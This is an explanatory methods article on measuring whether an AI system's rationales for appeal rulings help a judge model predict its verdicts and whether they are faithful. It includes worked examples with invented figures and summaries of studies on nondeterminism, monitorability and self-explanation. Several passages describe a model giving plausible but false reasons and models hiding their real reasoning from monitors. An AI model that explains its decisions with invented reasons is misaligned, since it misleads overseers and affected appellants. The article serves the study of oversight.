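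Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice of tokens, but the same prompt can still produce different answers because of rounding. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the software that runs language models may add numbers in a different order when it processes a prompt alone than when it processes it in a batch. The resulting probabilities differ very slightly, which is enough to change the output if two tokens are almost tied. When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, one changed token early on can change the rest of its argument.

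*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes work by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, who argue that the calculation is often exactly repeatable for a given batch. The results vary because a user's request joins a different batch each time. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the random pick. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) adds that hardware, which users often can't control, also affects the results.

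In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini produced different text about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B did so less than a tenth of the time. Differences in wording often leave the verdict unchanged, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1 mini gave inconsistent choices on 7 of the 29 questions at temperature zero and split evenly on one of them. Position may explain some of this inconsistency, since the study's main experiment shuffled the order of the two responses between trials.

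Numerical variation probably affects the input-only baseline more than the full-rationale score. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation has a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A judge's probabilities fall in that middle range more often when it doesn't see the rationale.

To see how much this matters, the tester can repeat the whole test at temperature zero. In the invented example, if 9 of the control judge's 400 answers change and 3 of the other judge's do, the gap can't have moved by more than 12/400, or 3 percentage points. Sending the two prompts for each appeal close together also helps. If all the control prompts run one week and the full prompts the next, a model update in between would affect only one condition.

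### When the producer would not repeat its verdict

The producer may give different verdicts on repeated runs of the same case. Suppose it refuses a particular appeal in 70% of runs. A judge that sees only the case can match the recorded verdict at most 70% of the time on average, even if it predicts the producer's refusal rate exactly.

In a changed-case test, the same limit applies even when the judge sees the explanation, because the producer's decision on the changed case is a new random sample. Qwen3-32B's normalised gain therefore could not have reached 100% in the test by Mayne and colleagues, who estimated the same kind of ceiling for Gemma 3 27B.

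| Producer | Measured normalised gain | Highest possible | Measured gain as a share of the highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

The two producers look equally good until the scores are adjusted for Qwen's greater inconsistency (last column). With baselines of about 71%, the ceilings correspond to accuracies of roughly 94% for Qwen and 97% for Gemma. The judges reached about 81% for both producers when given the explanations, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%, and only a small part for Gemma.

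In the same-case test, inconsistency can widen the gap instead. If the producer was equally likely to allow or refuse 40 of the 400 invented appeals and was consistent on the rest, a perfect control judge would match about 380 verdicts. With rationales that only revealed which way each of those 40 went, the judge could match all 400. That five-point gap would come from the producer's inconsistency, and a more erratic producer could make it larger. The rationale might give a fluent reason for refusing an appeal that the same producer would have allowed on the next run.

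Single draws can also penalise an honest explanation. On one dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily because the format required a choice. Mayne and colleagues point out that their test can't show whether this was true. They suggest comparing the distribution of the producer's answers with the distribution of the judge's, using either repeated draws or the models' probabilities.

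A tester with access to the producer can estimate the ceiling on input-only accuracy by running each appeal several more times at the settings used for the original rulings. A lower temperature would make the producer look more consistent than it was. The tester should find each appeal's most common verdict in some of the runs and score it against the rest, because scoring it on the same runs makes the estimate too high. An auditor who has only the past decisions has to report that the ceiling is unknown.

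### More cases or more draws

With a limited budget, the tester has to choose between judging more appeals and judging the same ones repeatedly. Miller's variance formula separates the two sources of noise. For *n* cases with *K* draws in each condition, it becomes

variance of the gap = (*B* + (*W*₁ + *W*₀)/*K*) / *n*

*B* is the variance between cases, which comes from rationales helping more on some appeals than on others. *W*₁ and *W*₀ are the average variances within a case, with and without the rationale, and come from the judge's answers varying between draws. Extra draws shrink only the *W* terms, while extra cases shrink all three terms.

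The invented example had a total variance of 0.15 with one draw. Suppose *B* is 0.07, *W*₁ is 0.03 and *W*₀ is 0.05:

| Cases (invented figures) | Draws per condition | Judge replies | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 800 | ± 3.8 points |
| 400 | 5 | 4,000 | ± 2.9 points |
| 800 | 1 | 1,600 | ± 2.7 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 4,000 | ± 1.7 points |

Doubling the number of appeals reduces the margin more than drawing five times from each, and requires less than half as many replies. Even unlimited draws on the original 400 appeals would leave a margin of 2.6 points. If adding an appeal requires nothing beyond the judge's replies, one draw per condition is always the most efficient choice.

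Appeals usually do cost something, because someone has to obtain and redact the files. If another case costs *c* and another pair of judge replies costs *r*, the best number of draws is

*K* = √((*W*₁ + *W*₀)/*B* × *c*/*r*)

With the invented variances and a file that costs as much as 20 pairs of replies, this gives about five draws. An auditor who cares only about these 400 appeals can drop *B* from the formula, which makes the margin 2.8 points with one draw and 1.2 with five.

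Wang's measurements suggest that repeated draws often help more than they do in this example. When he compared pairs of models on the same questions, variation between a model's answers to the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions, at least at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. But he compared different models' scores on tests with correct answers, and one judge reading two versions of a prompt may behave differently. A small pilot, for example ten draws per condition on 50 appeals, would show which source of noise is larger for the judge.

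Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeated draws. On one programming test, Wang found about the same total noise at 0.2 as at 0.8, but at 0.2 most of it came from the choice of questions. Miller gives an extreme case in which a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Going from temperature 1 to zero eliminates the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra draws can't reduce the variance between questions.

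Additional cases provide less information if they are closely related, like the charity's fifty template letters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from varying numbers of templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.65 points with 100 templates and 9.24 points with ten. But in a set of programming tasks, drawing 40 from only eight sources made no noticeable difference. *Position* (2025) also prioritizes the number of questions, but recommends at least three wordings of each so that the tester can estimate how much the wording matters.

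### Settings to fix, match and report

Drawing more samples can't remove the effect of the temperature or of the choice of judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends reporting such effects beside the main estimate. The tester should therefore choose one set of settings for the main result before seeing any gaps, then change the temperature and the reasoning budget one at a time and publish the gap after each change too.

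| Setting | Fix in advance and match in both conditions | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, with the two prompts for each case sent close together | Version, provider and dates |
| Temperature and top-p | One value of each, or the service's defaults if the tester can't set them | The values, and the gap at temperature zero as well as at a higher setting |
| Draws | The same number per case, with averaging instead of voting | Number of draws, and how often answers to the same prompt differed in each condition |
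| Reasoning | The same effort level and a generous token limit | Average tokens used and answers cut off, by condition |
| Random seed | A recorded seed, where the service accepts one | The seed, and the number of answers that changed when the test was repeated |
| Producer | The settings it used for the original rulings | How often it repeated its verdict, or that nobody could check |

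## How large a gap counts as evidence

No published study seems to set a minimum gap that counts as evidence. Mayne and colleagues define only two points on their normalised scale, 0 for no benefit and 1 for perfect prediction. Poché and colleagues ask testers to report effect sizes and statistical significance but give no cut-off for either. Significance alone isn't enough, since most of the gains in their own study were significant but small compared with the variation between experimental settings.

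Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, come closest to giving a threshold. They tested whether written explanations of energy forecasts help a judge, and treated an effect as practically zero if it changed the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by less than 0.18 in either direction. That is roughly 5 percentage points at a baseline of 40%, and about 3 points at the invented example's baseline of 78%. The invented gap of 10 points, with an interval of 6.2 to 13.8, is well outside that range. The range separates trivial effects from larger ones, but it doesn't help a tester decide what a larger effect is evidence of.

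### Three claims a gap might support

Testers use the same gap to support three different claims:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Usefulness: the rationales help this judge name the verdicts | A gap clear of zero, measured against a control that differs only in lacking the rationale |
| Information: the rationales reveal something about the verdicts that the cases don't | A gain that the judge couldn't have achieved by reasoning better about the case |
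| Faithfulness: the rationales report what produced the verdicts | Evidence that the producer would have ruled differently if the stated considerations had been different |

Usefulness is the easiest to establish, and some researchers claim only that. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* distinguishes an explanation's usefulness from its faithfulness and measures usefulness through prediction.

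Faithfulness is the most demanding of the three claims, but it can be true when the other two are false. Suppose an appeal in the invented example arrived three months late, and the producer refused it for that reason and said so in the rationale. The rationale is faithful, but it doesn't help a judge that can read the dates, and it adds no information to the file. A tester therefore can't rank the claims on one scale and treat a larger gap as evidence for a more demanding claim.

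### What a gain would mean for an ideal reader

If a perfect reader predicts the verdict more accurately from the input and rationale than from the input alone, the rationale contains information about the verdict. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves this for monitors, which are models that read another model's reasoning to detect misbehaviour such as cheating on a programming test. The proof also applies to rationales and verdicts.

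Their ideal reader knows exactly how likely the producer is to give each verdict on each case, and how each possible rationale changes those probabilities. It always names the likelier verdict. Let *δ* be the accuracy it gains from the rationale. The bound is

0 ≤ *δ* ≤ √(2 × *I*(V; R | C))

where *I*(V; R | C) is the conditional mutual information: the average amount by which the rationale R reduces uncertainty about the verdict V for a reader who already has the case C. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A verdict that could equally well go either way has 0.693 nats of uncertainty.

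The proof has three steps:

1. Without the rationale, the ideal reader's chance of a match is the probability of the likelier verdict. The rationale changes the probabilities, and the largest of them can't rise by more than the sum of all the changes.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that sum to √(2*K*), where *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones.
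3. The average of a set of square roots is never more than the square root of their average, and the average of *K* over cases and rationales is exactly *I*(V; R | C).

Rearranging the bound gives the least information that could produce a given gain:

*I*(V; R | C) ≥ *δ*²/2 = 0.10²/2 = 0.005 nats

If the invented example's 10 points were an ideal reader's true gain, they would guarantee only about 0.005 nats of information, less than 1% of the uncertainty in an evenly balanced verdict. This minimum is slightly lower than it needs to be because the first step of the proof counts both the probability that one verdict gains and the same probability that the others lose. Counting it once raises the minimum to 2*δ*², or 0.02 nats. A rationale that moves the reader from 50–50 to 60–40 carries almost exactly that amount.

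These figures are minimums, and the actual amount may be much larger. If the ideal reader was 78% sure of the verdict on every invented appeal, and every rationale left it 88% sure of one verdict or the other, the rationales would carry about 0.16 nats each. Anwar and colleagues also calculate how much information a reader needs to reach a target accuracy. For an evenly balanced two-way verdict, 70% accuracy takes at least 0.119 bits, 90% takes 0.531 and 99% takes 0.919.

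However, rationales can carry information without improving the reader's accuracy. Suppose the reader starts at 70% for "refused", and half the rationales lower that to 55% while the other half raise it to 85%. The rationales carry 0.055 nats of information, nearly three times the 0.02-nat minimum for a 10-point gain, but accuracy doesn't improve because the reader still answers "refused" every time.

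The bound also doesn't depend on where the information comes from. A rationale that includes "The appeal is refused" removes all uncertainty about the verdict, and Anwar and colleagues note that reasoning which only contains excerpts of the output can meet their condition. A tester who wants to know whether the reasons are informative still has to account for rationales that leak the verdict.

### Help without new information

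The bound doesn't apply to a real judge, because a real judge may not have used everything in the case. Suppose the invented producer applied the rules mechanically, so that every verdict followed from the file. An ideal reader would match all 400 verdicts without a rationale, and *I*(V; R | C) would be zero. But a real judge might overlook a date on page 40 of a long file. If the rationale gives the dates when the decision letter went out (3 March) and the appeal arrived (9 May), the judge can apply the time limit correctly. The rationale then helps the judge match the verdict, even though it adds nothing about the producer that wasn't already in the file.

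*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) explains that processing a message, for example by decrypting it, can create usable information for a reader with limited computing power, even though in ordinary information theory processing can't add information. Anwar and colleagues accept that their analysis leaves out this effect. They explain that a real monitor may do better by reading a model's reasoning than its output, even though an ideal monitor never would, because the reasoning spells out features that are hard to extract from the output.

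The measured gap therefore has three parts:

measured gap = ideal reader's gain + control judge's shortfall − full-rationale judge's shortfall

A shortfall is the difference between the ideal reader's accuracy and the judge's in the same condition. If an ideal reader would match 98% of the invented verdicts from the case alone and 99% with the rationale, and the judge matches 78% and 88%, the judge's shortfalls are 20 and 11 points. The judge's 10-point gap then consists of the one point an ideal reader would gain from the rationale and nine points from the judge using the case file better.

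The tester can't measure the ideal reader's accuracy, but two checks help separate information from assistance. In the first, another model writes notes on each case without seeing the verdict or the rationale, and the control judge receives those notes. The notes can't contain anything about the producer's ruling that the case doesn't. If they raised the control judge in the invented example from 312 matches to 328, at least 4 of the 10 points would be available without any information from the producer. The other 6 points could still include some assistance, since the producer may have analysed the files better than the note-writer did.

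The other check uses rulings known to be wrong. Of the 60 invented rulings the panel found wrong, the control judge matched 28. Suppose that with the rationales it matched 46 of them, along with 306 of the 340 correct rulings. Better reasoning about the rules would lead the judge away from a wrong ruling, so the 18 extra matches are hard to explain by saying the rationales helped it apply the rules. The rationales must have revealed something about how this producer ruled, though it may have been only the verdict. Repeating the check on rationales that never state the verdict would show whether they reveal anything more, if enough of them concern wrong rulings.

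### Substitute rationales

Neither check shows that the producer acted on the reasons it gives. A capable writer can argue persuasively for almost any decision without knowing how anyone reached it. To find out how much of the gap such a writer could produce, the tester can replace each rationale with one written by another model, in the same format and at a similar length. That model receives the case and the producer's verdict but must not see the original rationale.

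Mayne and colleagues made this comparison in their changed-case test. They replaced each producer's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. To avoid favouritism, they used only judges from outside both families. The results are averages for three producers from each family:

| Producer's family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation | Difference, points (95% interval) | Other model's gain as a share of own |
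|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) | 92% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped the judges more than explanations from other models did. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the advantage may come from a model's access to its own hidden reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also had an advantage. Explanations from other models still achieved roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so any competent model that knew the question and the answer could have provided most of what helped the judges.

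Other studies disagree about whether models explain or predict themselves better than other models can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that trained models explained their own internal workings better than other models did, even when the others were more capable. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict both their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage, and suggests that an explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining itself. These studies used specially trained models and different kinds of explanation, so they don't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues' table, but they make it unsafe to assume that a producer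 has any advantage.

A clear advantage would still not prove insight. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model can predict its own behaviour by self-simulation, working out the response it would give and then describing it. The producer in the invented example might mention a hospital letter because it can tell that it would have allowed the appeal if the letter had covered the right dates. An outsider can't run that check as easily, so the producer could have an advantage without knowing why it would respond that way.

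Suppose judges in the invented example match 344 verdicts, or 86%, with substitute rationales. The substitutes' gap is 8 points, so only 2 of the original 10 points are specific to the producer. If judges matched the verdict only with the producer's own rationale on 20 appeals, and only with the substitute on 12, the 2-point advantage has a margin of error of about 2.8 points. The true advantage could be between −0.8 and 4.8 points, and the tester would need about 1,600 appeals for an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 2 points.

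A small advantage results partly from the same-case design. If the producer misread a date and refused an appeal for lateness, a substitute writer might find a different reason for refusal, and the judge would answer "refused" from either rationale. Giving the appeal an earlier filing date would separate the two reasons, so a tester who can query the producer should also compare rationales on changed cases.

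The gap also depends on the writer's skill. A writer stronger than the producer may write clearer rationales and hide a real advantage in the producer's, while a weaker writer's poor prose may make the producer's rationales seem to have an advantage they lack. Using two or three writers of about the producer's ability reduces this problem. The tester should also check how often each set of rationales states the verdict outright, because a model asked to defend a given verdict may state it more often than the producer did.

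### How far a gap should move belief

A gap is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that faithful rationales are more likely than invented ones to produce it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of faithfulness after the test = odds before × (chance of such a gap if faithful / chance of such a gap if invented)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose 80% of producers with faithful rationales would show a gap like the one in the example, and so would 60% of producers that invent their reasons. The ratio is then 80/60, or 1.33, and a tester who began with even odds should now put the probability of faithfulness at 1.33/2.33, or 57%. Even a highly significant gap, one that luck would produce less than once in a million tests, could raise the probability by only these 7 points. Significance is evidence against luck, but the main alternative to faithfulness is a well-written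 false rationale, which also produces a real gap.

With the same figures, finding no gap is stronger evidence than finding one. No gap would appear for 20% of faithful producers and 40% of inventive ones, so finding none lowers the probability that the producer is faithful from 50% to 33%. This assumes that the cases left room for a gap.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) provides some evidence about the true ratio. The researchers edited the facts stored in a model to create pairs of models that gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one version would answer no because it was edited to list her as a researcher, and the other because it was edited to list her as a lawyer. Each explanation is faithful to one version and unfaithful to the other. The researchers then checked how often various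 metrics scored the faithful explanation higher.

One of those measures was the gap, computed for each question. Over four tasks and two models, it ranked the faithful explanation higher in only 0.5% to 7.7% of pairs. Ties counted against the measure, and they were common because the score on a single question can only be −1, 0 or 1 and two explanations for the same answer usually lead the judge to the same reply. The low rates therefore don't mean that the gap tended to rank false explanations higher. They mean that it rarely separates a true reason from a false one when both support the same answer, which implies a likelihood ratio close to 1 in a same-case test.

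The study has limits. The two main models had 7 and 9 billion parameters, although the result was stable for models of up to 72 billion. The edits also worked poorly on one task, so some explanations labelled faithful may have been unfaithful.

Comparing the gap with the substitute's gap could give a better ratio. If 40% of faithful producers and 10% of inventive ones would clearly beat a substitute, a clear win has a ratio of 4 and raises a 50% probability to 80%. All these percentages are invented, and real ones have to be measured on producers whose reasons are known. For example, a tester could instruct several models to refuse any appeal that mentions a solicitor, have half of them report that rule and half give some other reason, and record how often each group passes the test. These figures would still be approximate, because models that hide a rule on instruction may behave differently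 from models that don't know their own reasons.

### When the gap is small or zero

Poché and colleagues note that a small gap can mean that the rationales contain nothing new to the judge, or that the judge did not use them because solving the case directly was easier. Gains and losses can also cancel out, and the test may have too few cases to detect a modest effect.

A small gap does not imply that the rationales are unfaithful. If the control judge matched 396 of 400 verdicts without seeing the rationales, even perfect rationales could raise the match rate by only 1 percentage point. A baseline that high makes the test uninformative about faithfulness, so the tester needs harder cases.

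The energy study shows how carefully a tester has to read such results. Lukassen and colleagues used a program that forecasts a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of 60 forecasts, and the same two models acted as judges. Four of the five experiments compared accuracy with and without the explanations:

| Judge's task | Without explanation | With explanation |
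|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how a forecast changes when its inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate a new forecast's error after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Detect that a forecast relies on corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In the first three rows, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The explanations described forecasts made from corrupted inputs as if nothing were wrong, which made the judges significantly worse at detecting the corruption.

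The remaining experiment repeated the error-estimation task with a placebo, an explanation written for a different week. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo, and again the differences were no larger than chance would produce. On a five-point scale, the judges' average confidence rose from 3.81 with no explanation to 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Higher confidence alone is therefore not good evidence that the content helped when a tester scores a judge's probabilities.

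The explanations had little chance to raise accuracy because they put into words numbers that the judge saw in both conditions. Those numbers showed how much each input had pushed the forecast up or down. The explanations also weren't self-explanations, since language models wrote them about a separate forecasting program. The study is good evidence that fluent prose isn't useful in itself, but weak evidence about the reasons an AI gives for its own verdicts.

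The result also doesn't prove that the benefit was zero. For the first row of the table, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.47 to 1.48, which at that baseline is roughly a loss of 17 points to a gain of 10. The data are compatible with a benefit as large as the one in the invented example. Lukassen and colleagues recognise that a non-significant result can't show there is no effect. They would accept that an effect was practically zero if at least 95% of its estimated probability fell inside their narrow range. When they compared the explanations with the barest prompt in the error-estimation task, the figure was 34.8%.

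A tester can show that a gap is practically zero by choosing the largest gap that would be too small to matter and checking that the whole interval lies within that limit in both directions. With a limit of 3 points and as many changed answers as in the invented example, this takes nearly 700 appeals even if the observed gap is exactly zero.

### A decision rule

Since no single size will do, a tester can ask four questions about the gap, fixing the details before seeing any results:

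1. Is it clear of zero? Its 95% interval should lie entirely above zero.
2. Is it larger than the spread across prompt formats and sampling settings? If the largest and smallest gaps differ by more than the main gap, its size depends too much on choices that have nothing to do with the rationales.
3. Does it survive the leakage adjustment? If not, the judge may simply have read the verdict.
4. Is it larger than the substitute's gap? The difference needs its own interval, also above zero.

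The first two questions bear on usefulness. The leakage adjustment bears on whether the reasons themselves are informative, and the substitute on whether they are specific to the producer. The invented producer's results are mixed:

| Question | Invented result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of zero? | 10 points (6.2 to 13.8) | Yes |
| Larger than the spread? | Gaps of 6 to 16 points, or 6 to 14 without unanswered appeals | Only after leaving out unanswered appeals |
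| Survives the leakage adjustment? | 5.3 points (0.6 to 10.0) | Barely |
| Larger than the substitute's gap? | 2 points larger (−0.8 to 4.8) | Not shown |

As first measured, the gaps ran from 6 to 16 points across templates, a spread of 10, which is no smaller than the main gap. The 16-point gap came from the template with a "not provided" field, where the control judge left 30 appeals unanswered. Excluding those appeals reduces that template's gap to 10 points. The widest gap is then 14 points, from the template that lists "allowed" first, and the spread is 8. The tester can use the smaller spread only if the plan already specified how to treat unanswered appeals. Even the smallest gap, 6 points, would have a margin of about 4, so the conclusion that the rationales help this judge doesn't depend on the choice of template.

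The evidence that the reasons carry information is weaker. The adjusted score is barely above zero, and the adjustment doesn't completely remove leakage. On the 80 appeals without leakage, the gap was −2.5 points, with a margin of 8.5. Extra matches on wrong rulings would be stronger evidence if they also appeared where the rationale never states the verdict.

An auditor could therefore report that the rationales help this judge predict this producer's verdicts, and that some of the benefit may come from the content of the reasons. The auditor could also report that the test gave no good evidence that the reasons are the producer's own. That last finding isn't evidence of deception, because a same-case test with 400 appeals would often miss a small advantage.

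A larger test could change the answers to the four questions even if the rationales stayed the same. A 3-point gap from several thousand appeals might pass all four if it hardly varied between prompts and the substitutes produced no gap, while a 15-point gap would fail if a substitute produced one just as large.

### Prediction and causation

A producer could pass all four questions and still give false reasons. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this objection to a tool with a similar design. In that tool, one copy of a language model describes an internal state of the model in English, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the state. The description could still be wrong about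 what the state does.

The same problem arises with the appeals. Suppose people who appeal late also tend to write short letters, and the invented producer refuses appeals because the letters are short but cites lateness in its rationales. A judge that reads the rationales will predict the refusals well, because lateness and short letters usually occur together, even though lateness has no influence on the verdict.

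Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that intervene on the supposed cause. In their main example, researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the interpretation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed that way. Even this test has a weakness, because the researchers identified the activity with the help of a second model trained to imitate the first. The test also takes a lot of work for each prompt.

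For the appeals, the tester can instead edit the file, first changing the filing date while keeping the letter the same, then lengthening the letter while keeping the original date. This would show which change affects the producer's verdict. The test requires access to the producer, which an auditor of past decisions may not have.

The usual reply is that overseers can benefit from predictions even if they don't know the cause. Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do on related inputs, and that today's explanations do so often enough to be worth keeping. Explanations in ordinary language are also easy to read and to question further. Someone deciding whether to let a system handle next month's appeals needs to know how it will rule, and a rationale that helps predict its rulings is useful whatever its origin.

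The reply is more convincing for changed cases than for the same case, where the overseer already has the verdict and doesn't need to predict it. A same-case gap can offer evidence that a reader can work out the decision from the file and the stated reasons. An appellant needs to be able to do at least that to contest a refusal, even if the reasons aren't the true cause of the decision.

Predictive value is also least dependable where oversight matters most. If lateness and short letters stopped occurring together, perhaps because a charity began helping late appellants write longer letters, the invented producer's rationales would become misleading. Mayne and colleagues caution that their measure describes average cases and may not give enough assurance where a single failure would be serious. They also leave open whether results from models with no reason to hide their reasoning apply to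 models that do have a reason. An auditor who relies on predictive value should therefore measure the gap separately on unusual appeals and repeat the test when the kinds of appeal change.
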